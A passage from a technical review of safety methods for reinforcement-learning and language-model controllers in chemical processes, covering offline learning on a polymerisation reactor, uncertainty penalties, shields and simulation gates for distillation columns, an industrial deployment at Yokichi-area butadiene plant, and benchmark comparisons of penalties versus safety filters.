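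The correction uses only the slope of the prediction, and R² is a very poor measure of the slope's accuracy. The network's inputs already include both setpoint errors, which change slowly. Suppose the cost is 30, and colder coolant would change it by 0.3 within the half-hour. A network whose output did not depend on the coolant would be wrong by only 1%, but its slope would be zero. The ordinary network's slopes were small at first and erratic later. The convex shape limits how closely the network can fit the data, and the researchers suggest that it makes the output depend more on the action.

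A convex function can still have its minimum in the wrong place. For the coolant, the two networks often gave slopes with opposite signs. The researchers describe the convex network's slope as consistently negative and read this as advice to lower the coolant temperature, but their formula subtracts the slope, so a negative slope raises the temperature. Either the plot or the interpretation has the wrong sign, and an engineer would want to know which before switching on the correction in an exothermic reactor.

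### The missing temperature limit

According to the study, thermal runaway begins at about 365 K, depending on how much monomer and initiator the reactor contains. The flat penalty of 1,000 for runaway applies when the temperature error e_T is below −50. The text describes this as a temperature that "drops below −50°C", which cannot be right for an overheating reactor.

The formula makes more sense if the error is the setpoint minus the measured temperature, the usual convention in control. An error below −50 then means the reactor is more than 50 K too hot, which is above 400 K for the 350 K setpoint and above 405 K for the 355 K setpoint. With the opposite convention, the penalty would apply below 300 K, which this reactor cannot reach because its feed arrives at 350 K and its coolant is never colder than 300 K. So the penalty most likely begins about 35 K above the temperature at which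 control is lost, and between 365 and 400 K the reward counts a runaway only as poor setpoint tracking.

Offline learning weakens the penalty further, because the records probably contain no run that incurred it. A run that spent five hours above 400 K would lose 10,000 points, while a perfect run earns roughly 2,000. If such a run set the zero point of the scale, ordinary runs would score above 80, but the recorded runs averaged between 39 and 53.

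The correction contains no temperature limit either. It lowers the sum of the temperature and polymer errors, counting 1 K as much as 1 kg of polymer per cubic metre. With the start-up targets, a reactor at 364 K with 80 kg of polymer per cubic metre has a total error of 14 + 20 = 34. An action that leads to 366 K and 83 kg lowers the total to 16 + 17 = 33, so the correction would favour it, even though it takes the reactor past the point where runaway begins.

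In the grade-up runs, the correction made cloning more aggressive. The initiator feed rose faster and settled closer to its upper limit, the polymer concentration overshot, and the reactor temperature swung more sharply at first. Here, extra initiator improves tracking but reduces the margin to runaway.

The researchers call the correction a safety layer and compare the cost to a Lyapunov function. But the program does not check that the cost falls as the reactor runs, and it cannot reject an action or hand over to a backup controller. The layer is better described as a second setpoint controller that adjusts the output of the first. It can still reduce risk indirectly, because a reactor close to 350 K is far from 365 K. The researchers mention that the cost could also include temperature or pressure violations, which would at least penalise the hazard itself.

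Other work on offline learning shows that an explicit limit requires a definition of which states are unsafe. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) defines a function h(s) that is positive exactly when a state violates the constraint, and learns from records that include both safe and unsafe runs. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a dataset to compute a shield that keeps the policy to its safety requirement with high probability, but someone must first specify which states are safe. For the polymerisation reactor, that would mean defining the runaway boundary in terms of temperature, monomer and initiator, and then estimating the initiator, which the controller does not measure.

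The study does not report how many violations occurred. It describes the corrected cloning runs as staying within safe bounds but does not state the bounds. Most of its detailed results come from the grade change up, in which the reactor cools from 355 to 350 K and runaway is least likely. The tests used the same simulated plant that produced the records. Even if 100 runs of one task were all safe, the true failure rate could still be 3%, at 95% confidence.

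### Keeping the optimiser near the data

A few months later, three of the same researchers replaced the trained policy with an optimisation that chooses each action while the plant runs (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025, *HOFLON*). They first fit a critic, an ensemble of decision trees, to the total discounted reward that followed each recorded action. Because these totals come directly from the records, training does not require taking a maximum over estimated values.

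The maximum returns at runtime, when the controller looks for the best action, and so does the temptation to pick an overestimated one. Durkin and colleagues therefore train an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses each recorded combination of state and action into four numbers and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar combinations well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its error φ serves as a measure of novelty. Every 30 minutes the controller solves

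maximise Q(s, a) − λ₁·φ(s, a) − λ₂·(change from the previous action)²

This takes about a quarter of a second. On the reactor start-up, Durkin and colleagues report these rewards over 100 runs:

| Controller | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded PI runs | 10,135 | 1,561 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 10,583 | 86 |
| HOFLON | 13,044 | 139 |

HOFLON's average reward was higher than that of the best recorded run. It can do this by combining good moves from different runs. On a simulated paper machine during a grade change, it controlled ash and moisture better than the recorded controllers did, but paper weight slightly worse.

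The lead over Q-learning may be partly due to a weak baseline. In the July study, Q-learning came close to the best recorded start-up, but here it was only a little better than the average one. This version of Q-learning used decision trees instead of neural networks, and the reward was also different.

HOFLON has no temperature limit in its reward or its optimisation, although Durkin and colleagues describe the start-up as a safety-critical task with tight temperature constraints. Its only protection is the preference for familiar actions. All the tests again used the same conditions as the historical records, so they could not show how much that preference contributes.

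### What happens without the penalty

The same group later addressed this by counting failures. In *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026) repeated the start-up with five separately trained critics and three sequences of measurement noise, giving 15 runs for each version of the controller. They also tried a Gaussian process as the critic, whose uncertainty σ about the average reward μ is large far from the data. The controller then maximises μ − κσ, with the same penalty on large moves, so it chooses an uncertain action only if μ is much higher than for the alternatives.

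| Critic and protection | Failed start-ups | Highest temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded PI runs | 4 of 100 | 360 K |
| Decision trees, no protection | 4 of 15 | 375 K |
| Decision trees, HOFLON's autoencoder penalty | 0 of 15 | 364 K |
| Decision trees, penalty 10,000 times larger | 0 of 15 | 357 K |
| Gaussian process, κ = 0 | 13 of 15 | 568 K |
| Gaussian process, κ = 3 | 0 of 15 | 356 K |

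The 13 failures with κ = 0 are the clearest examples of distribution shift. In every recorded start-up, the coolant stayed between 340.1 and 344.4 K, a small part of the permitted range of 280 to 400 K. Far from its data, this Gaussian process predicts the average recorded reward, so it rated untried actions about as highly as average ones. After a median of 10 hours, the controller set the coolant to 400 K and the reactor ran away.

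Chan and colleagues count a start-up as failed if its total reward is below 6,000, so a start-up can break a temperature limit without counting as failed. The two start-ups that did not fail with κ = 0 reached 374 to 375 K, well above the expected runaway temperature in the July study. HOFLON's hottest run came within about 1.5 K of that temperature. If a hazard study had set the maximum at 360 K, one of HOFLON's 15 runs would have exceeded it, as would eight of the 15 runs without the autoencoder.

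The autoencoder's contribution was partly luck. At its published weight, the penalty varied by at most 0.024 reward units across the possible actions in a typical state, while the critic's prediction varied by 247. The penalty still mattered because the critic's decision tree gives many neighbouring actions exactly the same value, so a tiny difference in penalty can break the tie. With a smoother critic, it could have had almost no influence.

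Similarity to the historical records is also a poor guide once the process has left the states they cover, because the action most like those in the records can still be wrong for a reactor that is too hot. Chan and colleagues combined the autoencoder, at its published weight, with another Gaussian process and κ = 0. The reactor soon reached states where the critic's values for all actions were nearly equal, so the autoencoder determined the choice. All 15 runs ended in runaway.

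This second Gaussian process and the first both had an R² of 0.98 on recorded runs. With κ = 0.5, the first stayed within the recorded conditions after 20 hours, while the second spent nearly all of that time outside them. As with the convex cost network, accuracy on past data did not predict how the critics would behave in control.

The result for κ = 3 is encouraging but limited. Even if the 15 runs had been independent, zero failures would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 18%, and the runs shared critics and noise sequences. Chan and colleagues also chose κ on the same three noise sequences. If σ is well calibrated, the true average reward of a single fixed action exceeds μ − 3σ with a probability of 99.87%. But the controller picks the action that looks best out of several hundred, so this probability does not apply to the action it picks. Every run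 started from the same state on the same plant, and Chan and colleagues state that they did not test disturbances or changed plant parameters.

### When the plant changes

A penalty on unfamiliar actions could make a changed plant harder to control. With κ = 3, the reactor settled near 350 K and the coolant at about 342 K, a difference of 8 K. If deposits cut the jacket's heat transfer by 30%, removing the same heat would require a difference of more than 11 K, or coolant below 339 K. No recorded run used coolant that cold, so the controller would be penalised for choosing the correct response.

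*Reinforcement Learning for Control of Valves* (2020) describes an older test in which a learned controller failed after researchers replaced the process around a valve with a slower, third-order one. The learned controller's output stuck near 35, even when they lowered the target. A PID controller also made large errors, but it still followed the target up and down.

In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) tested policies on a much larger scale, using a simulated paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant with 52 measurements and 12 manipulated variables. They added sensor noise, delays and drift to the paper machine tests, and noise, sticking valves and 21 built-in disturbances to the chemical plant tests. They counted a policy as unsafe if it failed in more than 5% of a mix of normal (70%) and stressed (30%) scenarios.

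Jang and colleagues also built a gate that determines whether a policy may run. It searches for the conditions in which the policy begins to fail, uses them to predict the risk, and adds a margin calibrated on 500 other policies. It then approves the policy, rejects it or abstains, in which case PID or MPC keeps control.

| Controller | Share of deployed policies that failed |
|---|---|
| PPO, trained without constraints | 29.4% |
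| PID | 22.3% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 12.8% |
| Policies approved by the gate | 4.4% |
| Approved by the gate, conditions 10% off | 7.2% |
| Approved by the gate, conditions 30% off | 19.4% |

The last two rows matter most for a plant that ages. The gate's statistical guarantee, which caps the chance of approving an unsafe policy at 10%, applies to the mixture of conditions the engineers specified. When real conditions differed from that mixture by 30%, nearly one approved policy in five was unsafe. Regular recalibration reduced this to 9.2%, but someone has to notice the change and collect new data.

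These are failure rates of policies, not counts of hazardous events. A run's score combines the share of time in violation, the severity of the worst cases and the recovery time, and the run fails if it scores below 0.8. Spending 10% of a run outside the limits directly lowers the score by only 0.05. The paper machine's limits also cover the weight and moisture of the paper, so many of these violations would spoil the paper without endangering anyone.

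Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, let the policy keep learning on the changed process. Their controller blends two proposals:

a = β(s)·a_MPC + (1 − β(s))·a_RL

The MPC has explicit limits but an inaccurate model. The weight β starts close to 1 in every state and falls where the learned action has performed better, so the MPC's action still dominates in states the process has rarely visited. Tian and colleagues tested this on several simulated systems, including a stirred-tank reactor, and report safe training even when the model's parameters were more than 60% off. The blend has no safety check of its own, so its safety depends on the MPC keeping enough margin for its model error and on β falling slowly enough.

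### Testing a policy without a simulator

All these tests ran in simulators, yet the main reason to learn from records is that a plant has no good simulator. Bloor and colleagues describe *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates from historical data how a new policy would perform, as useful but underexplored in process engineering. Like offline learning, it is limited because the records contain little information about actions that nobody took. Wang, Kontoravdi and Del Rio Chanona, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Bioprocess Optimization with Historical Data*, start from historical records because online training needs many interactions with the process. Bloor and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues then fine-tune the policy online, which reintroduces exploration.

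Durkin and colleagues suggest shadow trials, in which the controller records what it would have done while the existing system runs the plant. The operators at Yokkaichi did something similar for six months, but also applied the recommendations they accepted. A shadow trial can reveal a strange proposal, such as coolant at 400 K, without risk, but it cannot show where a long series of slightly different moves would have taken the reactor, because the existing controller keeps returning it to its usual state.

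Engineers can also limit what the policy can change. In *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor* (2021), a policy learned from safely generated batch data adjusts only the temperature setpoint of a PID controller. The setpoint is restricted to between 352 and 365 K, so errors in the policy's value estimates cannot move it outside that range. The policy reduced the deviation from the intended temperature by between 0.3% and about 37%, depending on the batch.

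## Distillation columns with a gate on the controller's moves

A fixed range for a setpoint, like the one on the Chylla-Haase reactor, has to be narrow enough for the worst situation the process may meet. A shield instead removes, in each state, only the actions that would leave no way to stay within the limits. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues explain how to compute one. Some of them introduced the method to reinforcement learning in 2018, and researchers have since tried it mostly on computer games, robots and self-driving cars.

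The engineer writes a specification in temporal logic and supplies an abstract model, a simplified version of the process with a finite number of states. The specification covers only safety, not purity or energy use. Software marks the states that break the specification, then treats control as a game against an environment that always makes the worst move the model permits.

### A shield for a small column

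An invented column shows the calculation. Its pressure P and the liquid level L at the bottom each have three permitted bands: low (1), normal (2) and high (3). Above the high pressure band, the relief valve opens. Below the low level band the reboiler runs dry, and above the high one the liquid reaches the bottom tray. The specification is

□( P ≤ 3 ∧ 1 ≤ L ≤ 3 )

Every five minutes the policy picks one of four moves:

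| Move | Change in pressure band | Change in level band |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 0 |
| More steam to the reboiler | +1 | −1 |
| Less steam to the reboiler | −2 | +1 |
| Less reflux | 0 | −1 |

The pressure cannot fall below band 1. In any five-minute period, the condenser may also lose some cooling, which raises the pressure by one band.

The program works backwards from the unsafe states. It looks for states in which every move could lead to a marked state, marks those too, and repeats until it finds no more. Here it finds one, high pressure combined with high level. Only less steam is certain to keep the relief valve shut, and it pushes the level over its limit. The other eight states are the *winning region*, the counterpart of a robust control-invariant set. The shield permits only moves that are certain to stay inside it:

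| Pressure | Low level | Normal level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Hold, less steam | All four | Hold, more steam, less reflux |
| Normal | Hold, less steam | Hold, less steam, less reflux | Less reflux |
| High | Less steam | Less steam | None |

At normal pressure and high level, "hold" would not break any limit in the next five minutes. The shield removes it because a loss of cooling would take the column to high pressure and high level, where no move is safe.

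### Blocking a move or replacing it

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses a move. In *pre-shielding*, the policy picks from a list of permitted moves. PPO and deep Q-learning have versions that accept such a list. In *post-shielding*, the policy chooses freely and the shield replaces an unsafe move with a safe one, perhaps the policy's second choice. Post-shielding works with almost any policy, but it can slow down exploration, and the algorithm must credit the reward to the move the shield made.

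Könighofer and colleagues demonstrate pre-shielding on a simulated drone that delivers packages while a second drone tries to hit it. The shielded drone never collided during training and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded drone took. The unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid collisions too, after having many. As in the Safety Supervisor's test, the shield used an exact model, which guaranteed in advance that it would prevent every collision.

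They stress that a shield's guarantee holds only as far as its model is accurate. If a complete condenser failure raises the pressure by two bands and the model doesn't include such a jump, the column can go from normal pressure straight to an open relief valve after a permitted "hold", even though the shield is working as designed. A column outside the winning region has no permitted moves, so the designer also has to define a fallback, such as cutting the steam.

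Where no move is safe against every possible disturbance, the model can include probabilities. The shield then permits an action if the lowest achievable risk of an unsafe state within the next h steps is at most ε. This does not cap the risk of a whole run at ε. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, a risky action fails 10% of the time, and the permitted risk over four steps is also 10%. The shield allows the action at every step because the policy could still avoid it afterwards, but a policy that takes it all four times fails with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. A shield that tracked past risks could cap the risk of a whole run, but it would be harder to compute and more restrictive.

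### Why columns are harder than reactors

The stirred tank under the Safety Supervisor had two state variables. A standard simulated column with 40 stages has 82, a composition and an amount of liquid for each stage and the condenser. Splitting each variable into two bands gives about 5 × 10²⁴ states, while current shielding methods handle billions. Könighofer and colleagues recommend leaving out variables that do not affect safety, and a shield for pressure and level could probably ignore most compositions. The liquid on the trays is harder to leave out because, when the steam falls, liquid that the rising vapour had held up can drain to the bottom and raise the level. A model without trays has to be built for the worst drainage every time, so the shield forbids more moves.

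Delays make some otherwise safe states unsafe. In the small column, reducing the reflux lowered the level within five minutes. If the change takes twenty minutes to reach the bottom, the state with normal pressure and high level also becomes unsafe. The pressure may rise in the first five minutes, and cutting the steam then pushes the level over its limit before the reflux change arrives. The model's state must also include the last four reflux moves, which increases the number of states from nine to 144.

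Many columns have no fast measurement of composition, so operators infer it from tray temperatures. When the exact state is uncertain, a shield can permit only moves that are safe in every state consistent with the measurements. If the level gauge in the small column gave the same reading for normal and high levels, the shield would permit only "less reflux" at normal pressure and no moves at high pressure. Könighofer and colleagues note that exact solutions for partly observed processes are hard or even impossible to compute, although cautious approximations exist.

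The two ends of a column also affect each other. Spielberg, Tulsyan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control*, an introduction for beginners, include an early example of a learned column controller that had to cope with this. Its policy sets the boilup (the rate at which the reboiler makes vapour) and the reflux. The compositions of the top and bottom products settle at

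y₁ = 0.878·u₁ − 0.864·u₂

y₂ = 1.0819·u₁ − 1.0958·u₂

where u₁ is the boilup and u₂ the reflux, in the model's own units. Raising the boilup alone by one unit shifts the products by 0.88 and 1.08. Raising both flows by one unit shifts them by only 0.014 in opposite directions, because the effects nearly cancel. Engineers call such a process *ill-conditioned*. To raise y₁ by one unit and lower y₂ by one, both flows must rise by about 72 units, and a 1% error in the boilup change then shifts the products by 0.6 and 0.8, most of the intended change. A shield for product purity would need a very accurate model of both effects.

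The flows in this example could range only from 0 to 50, so most pairs of targets were unreachable. Spielberg and colleagues trained only on pairs of targets at most half a unit apart, which left 31 of the 121 pairs on their grid. After 5,000 training episodes, the policy brought both products to their targets within 75 minutes from various starting points. The model was linear, and the example had no limit on pressure or level.

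The method restrained the valves only during training, by shrinking the learning signal near the end of their range. On a simulated paper machine, the same kind of controller went beyond its training range of 0 to 100 to reach the highest target. Spielberg and colleagues warn that violations may occur during training and call safe operation a high priority for further research.

### A gate that simulates the next half-hour

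A program can simulate only the proposed move from the present state, which avoids working out every state in advance. Rosenthal (2026) tests this kind of gate on the 40-stage column in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*.

The supervisor in this study is a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rather than a reinforcement-learning policy, and it was not trained on the column. Every five minutes it receives a description of the process and proposes a target composition for each product. An ordinary linear MPC then adjusts the reflux and boilup. The gate is still informative because it checks only the targets and would treat those from a learned policy the same way. However, the rejection rates are specific to this language model, and the study does not cover how a gate affects training.

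For every proposal, the gate goes through these steps:

1. It copies the column's present state into a simulator.
2. It simulates the next 30 minutes with the proposed targets, assuming that the feed stays as it is.
3. It checks nine constraints, which cover the purity of both products, the liquid in the condenser and reboiler, physically possible compositions and flows, and the range of the actuators.
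4. If all nine hold, it accepts the proposal. Otherwise it uses the last accepted targets and records which constraint failed and by how much.

A simulation that fails to finish also counts as a rejection. If the gate rejects the first proposal of a run, the run ends because there are no earlier targets to use.

None of the constraints limits the pressure, so the gate would not stop the supervisor from raising it towards the point where the relief valve opens. The gate mostly enforced limits on product quality. The top product had to contain between 97% and 99% of the lighter component, and the bottom product at most 3%. The operator's targets were 99% for the top product and 1% for the bottom.

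The gate also checks less than a shield does. Its test assumes that the targets stay the same for half an hour, and it does not check whether an acceptable proposal will exist afterwards. The fallback does not have to pass the test.

### Where the gate helped and where it stopped the column

Rosenthal ran the gated supervisor at four feed conditions, each with four disturbances and one undisturbed case, ten times each. A full run lasted an hour and contained 12 decisions. The gate rejected 590 of 1,839 proposals, or 32%, but the rate depended heavily on the conditions:

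| Feed flow and share of light component | Disturbance | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Normal flow, 50% | None, or flow up 20% | 0 of 240 |
| Normal flow, 50% | Flow down 20%, or composition up or down 10% | 330 of 360 |
| 20% above normal, 55% | Flow up 20% | 23 of 120 |
| 20% above normal, 45% | Flow up 20% | 24 of 120 |
| 20% below normal, 55% | All five cases | 50 of 50 |

The gate was most useful at the two high flows. When the flow rose further, the language model often set its next target to whatever purity the disturbed column had reached. The purity then fell again, and the model lowered the target to match. Without the gate, this happened in 6 of 10 runs at one of these flows and 5 of 10 at the other. In one example, the light component in the bottom product was heading toward 69%, against a limit of 3%.

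The gate accepted the first steps of each drift, because every single target looked harmless for the next 30 minutes. It intervened once the simulation crossed a limit. By then the last accepted targets were themselves well off the specification, so the gate stopped the drift without reversing it. The table gives the error for each version, which adds up the distance from the operator's targets over the hour:

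| Feed condition | Median error without gate | Median error with gate | Median error without gate, clearer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| High flow, 55% | 6.40 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| High flow, 45% | 2.41 | 0.51 | 0.10 |

The clearer prompt added one instruction that made clear which target to hold. No run drifted with it, and the error fell further than with the gate. Correcting the supervisor was therefore the better remedy for this fault, although an engineer can only do that once the fault has been found.

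Rosenthal does not count constraint violations in the ungated runs, so it is unknown how much the gate reduced them. The gate did not remove them all. At normal flow, the top product often settled between 0.004 and 0.063 percentage points above the 99% limit. The gate then rejected the operator's own targets and replaced them with the same targets, which accounts for 221 of the 590 rejections. These violations were harmless because the product was only slightly too pure.

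A target placed exactly on a limit caused 534 of the 590 rejections. Rosenthal proposes moving the target inside the limit but did not test this. A target of 98.9% would leave a margin of 0.1 percentage points, which is more than the largest overshoot in the tests. The spacing between an operating limit and a trip follows the same reasoning.

At low flow, the gate made control much worse. Without it, the supervisor had worked well, with no drift in ten runs and a median error of 0.08. With the gate, all 50 runs ended at the first decision. The simulated purity exceeded its limit by 0.05 percentage points within six seconds, before any disturbance began, and there were no earlier targets to fall back on. One other run ended the same way after the language model made a poor first proposal for an undisturbed column. A real column needs a controller at all times, so a usable gate would have to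 hand over to an MPC with fixed targets.

In an earlier series of runs, 7 of the gate's 48 rejections at high flow blocked the supervisor's attempt to return to the specification. This did not happen in the main series.

At normal flow, the gate improved control in two of the three cases with many rejections and changed nothing in the third. After a 20% drop in feed flow, for example, the error fell from 0.20 to 0.06 because the gate overrode the language model at every decision after the first. In 318 rejections across the whole study, the gate replaced a target that differed from the operator's specification with the specification itself.

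The MPC with fixed targets would have been the better choice in such cases. In a larger test over 16 feed conditions, the ungated supervisor's error after a disturbance was about ten times the MPC's. A second language model's error after disturbances was about twice the MPC's. When the column started far from its targets, however, the ungated supervisor's error was only about a third of the MPC's. Rosenthal therefore recommends MPC for routine control and a gated language model only when the column has to move to a new operating point.

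In all these tests the gate had a perfect model, because its simulator was the same program as the simulated column. It also started from the exact values of all 82 variables. On a real column, engineers would have to estimate most of these values, and an error of 0.05 percentage points was enough to determine whether the column could run at all. The study's 100% interception rate means little for the same reason, and Rosenthal points out that it follows from the way the gate defines a violation.

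### The working column at Yokkaichi

The reinforcement-learning policy on the butadiene column at ENEOS Materials has simpler protection. The published accounts mention rule-based limits, alarms and interlocks, but no computed shield or simulation of each move. Nearly all of them come from Yokogawa or the plant's staff.

JSR, which owned the plant during the first trial, began the project with Yokogawa in August 2020. The policy learned in a simulator in about 30 trials, according to *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article in Chemical Processing by a Yokogawa vice president. Most simulated studies use thousands of episodes, and so few trials can include few rare faults. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers then compared the policy with past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and later with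 live data. They also asked experienced operators whether its instructions were satisfactory.

The 35-day trial passed the companies' own test of 30 days of continuous control and ended only when the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance. All the product met its specification. Yokogawa reports no problems over the following year, when the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C between summer and winter.

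In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff describe a model that operates within 5% of the target level, and they hope to reach 2%. They do not explain whether software enforces the 5% limit or the model usually stays within it. The accounts do not give the reward or the values of the other limits.

Operators can stop the policy and return to conventional control at any time. During the 35 days, some operators phoned a member of the production team several times to ask whether they should, because the policy moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. None took over. A phone call may be fast enough for a liquid level that operators used to correct every 15 minutes, but it would be too slow for a sudden loss of condenser cooling. Yokogawa and JSR also planned responses to AI system malfunctions but did not publish them.

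The evidence on distribution shift is less clear than the announcements suggest. In 2023 the companies described the model as robust because the same model stayed in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. The later interview article reports that a new, more stable version went into operation in April 2022, after the scheduled shutdown. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns, but the years of operation still cover more than one version of the policy, which engineers had refined with data from the plant.

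A Yokogawa vice president told Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023) that the companies had also checked the model against the Japanese government's guidelines for reliable AI. The check was not independent, because a leading member of the project from each company had sat on the committee that wrote the guidelines. A revision of the guidelines clarifies how such a check relates to a HAZOP, according to *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, a summary from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA). A set of worked examples from FDMA (2021) includes a Yokogawa and JSR case on optimising operation, but the case's title does not name the process.

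ENEOS Materials reports more than four years without problems related to the model. Even if that means no dangerous failures, the true rate of such failures could be as high as 0.75 a year, at 95% confidence. The accounts don't include how often an interlock tripped or how often operators have stopped the policy since the trial. Those counts would matter for the plant's plan to try the same method next on the downstream polymerisation process.

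## Direct comparisons of penalties, constrained learning and filters

No published study appears to run penalties, constrained learning and a safety filter on the same reactor or column and count violations both in training and in use. Rosenthal tested a gate on a column but did not compare it with a penalised policy, and Brandner and Lucia tested penalties on a reactor without a filter. PC-Gym, the collection of process simulators from Bloor and colleagues, could be used for such a comparison. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) counts violations throughout training for eight constrained algorithms, but on planning and operations problems. The best controlled comparisons come from robotics.

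### Defining a safe region by simulation

The most complete direct comparison is *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, a June 2026 study by Kai Yun, Zeyang Li and Navid Azizan at MIT. Their method starts from a small region around a steady state, where a linear controller provably keeps the system within its limits. Outside that region, a *backup policy* steers the system back to it. A state counts as safe if a simulation of the backup policy from that state reaches the small region within a fixed time without breaking any limit. Together these states form a control-invariant set, which the method does not need to compute in advance.

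For example, suppose the backup policy for the stirred tank in the Safety Supervisor study is full cooling until a linear controller takes over near 350 K. A state at 354 K with 0.5 mol of reactant per litre is safe, because the simulated temperature falls from there. With 0.6 mol per litre, the state is unsafe because the temperature passes the 355 K limit after about three seconds.

Yun and colleagues first train the backup policy. Its reward is β^N, with β below 1, if it reaches the small region in N steps, and zero if it breaks a limit, so faster recoveries receive more reward. They then freeze the backup policy and train another policy for the actual task, with a *projection layer* at its output that replaces each proposed action with the nearest admissible one.

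To find the admissible actions, the program simulates the backup policy from the current state and calculates how a small change in the current action would shift each point on the simulated path. This turns the barrier condition at each point into a linear inequality on the action. The larger of the two tests needs 110 inequalities, and each decision takes 0.6 milliseconds.

The backup policy's action always satisfies these inequalities, so the program has a solution everywhere in the safe region. The simple temperature barrier, by contrast, could require coolant colder than the plant can supply. The learned backup network needs no separate verification, because the simulation checks it from every state. A poor backup policy shrinks the safe region but does not invalidate the guarantee.

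### Following a path outside the limits

Yun and colleagues compared eight controllers on two simulated machines. The first is a vehicle following a path that swings 2.5 m to either side of the lane's centre, although the vehicle must stay within 1.8 m of the centre. The second is a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), modelled with ten state variables, flying a vertical loop that reaches 3.5 m under a ceiling at 3 m. In both tasks, crossing the limit increases the reward, as it may in a reactor if a higher temperature increases output.

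Four of the controllers have no filter. Two use soft actor-critic (SAC) with a penalty of 1 or 1,000 for each step outside the limits. Another uses SAC with a learned Lagrange multiplier, and the fourth uses constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which keeps each policy update small and within the violation budget. Both constrained methods have a violation budget of zero.

The other four operate on each action at runtime. CBF-RL uses a barrier function. Model predictive shielding switches to a recovery policy when the proposed action would make recovery impossible. The last two use the projection layer, one with a hand-designed backup policy and the other with a learned one.

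The researchers trained each method ten times and tested every trained policy in 1,000 runs. They report the average tracking error over the middle half of the ten policies instead of the return. The reward is the negative of a weighted tracking cost, so a smaller error broadly means a higher return.

| Method | Vehicle: runs with a violation | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: runs with a violation | Quadrotor: position error |
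|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, penalty 1 | 98.2% | 0.53 m | 52.7% | 1.00 m |
| SAC, penalty 1,000 | 0% | 1.11 m | 0.1% | 1.14 m |
| SAC, learned multiplier | 70.0% | 0.52 m | 41.4% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 35.8% | 2.51 m | 30.0% | 10.62 m |
| CBF-RL, filter kept in use | 0% | 1.75 m | 0% | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 2.2% | 0.68 m | 0% | 1.99 m |
| Projection layer, hand-designed backup | 0% | 0.97 m | 0% | 1.34 m |
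| Projection layer, learned backup | 0% | 0.53 m | 0% | 0.59 m |

The penalty of 1 was too low. When the path is 2.5 m from the centre, a vehicle that stays at the 1.8 m limit loses 7.6 units of reward per step, while one that crosses the limit to follow the path loses 1.

With a penalty of 1,000, the controller was almost as safe as with the filters. It had no violations on the vehicle and about ten in 10,000 runs on the quadrotor, the worst by 4 mm. But it performed worse, with twice the learned backup's sideways error on the vehicle. The path itself leaves the permitted lane, so no safe vehicle could have an error below about 0.35 m. The learned backup came fairly close to that minimum.

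Yun and colleagues tried only these two penalty weights, so an intermediate weight might have tracked better without more violations. The right weight would also change with the algorithm's settings. *Viability of Future Actions* found that the smallest sufficient penalty rises with SAC's weight on randomness, and that a large enough weight on randomness outweighs any fixed penalty.

Both constrained methods did badly. On each machine, at least one of the ten policies from each method broke the limits in every test run. With CPO, 70% of the quadrotor's runs counted as safe, but the study sets no lower limit on altitude, so a run in which the quadrotor falls can still count as safe. The average error of more than 10 m on a loop 3 m across suggests that this happened in some runs.

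The baselines mostly used training settings chosen for the new method, which may have disadvantaged them. But other comparisons found similar results. In *SB-TRPO* (2025), no constrained method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks of Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tests. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) reports that CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO often earned more reward than its shielded policy, but with safety violations.

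*Learning When to Act* is a particularly clean comparison because both of its methods used the same one-step safety check. One overrode any action that failed the check, and the other only subtracted a learned penalty. On a quadrotor, the override method had no violations, while the penalised policy had a violation rate of 35% at its best point in training and 59% at the end.

Filters can also perform poorly. CBF-RL's sideways error of 1.75 m is about what a vehicle would have if it ignored the path and drove straight down the middle of the lane. Its barrier function covered too small a region, and on the quadrotor its filter could adjust only the thrust, not the rotation. Model predictive shielding violated the vehicle's limits in 2.2% of runs, apparently because it switched rapidly between policies near the edge.

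The two projection layers differ only in the backup policy, so comparing them shows how a larger safe region affects performance. On the vehicle, the learned backup could recover from 33% of the tested states and the hand-designed one from 23%. Near the quadrotor's ceiling, the figures were 69% and 36%. The larger region roughly halved the main tracking error on both machines. This suggests that engineers should put effort into a reactor's backup controller even if it rarely has to act, because it determines how close to the limit the normal policy can operate.

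### Filtering from the start or only in use

An engineer could train a policy without restrictions in a simulator and add a safety filter when deploying it at the plant. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) supports this approach. In that paper, a learned filter made an unconstrained policy much safer and still let it reach its target. Balancing these goals was difficult with penalties during training.

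Yun and colleagues measured what the late addition costs. They took the best of their ten quadrotor policies and the unrestricted policy from which its training had started, and ran each test 1,000 times:

| Projection layer | Runs with a violation | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| In training and in use | 0% | 0.50 m |
| Only in use | 0% | 0.91 m |
| Only in training | 100% | 0.84 m |

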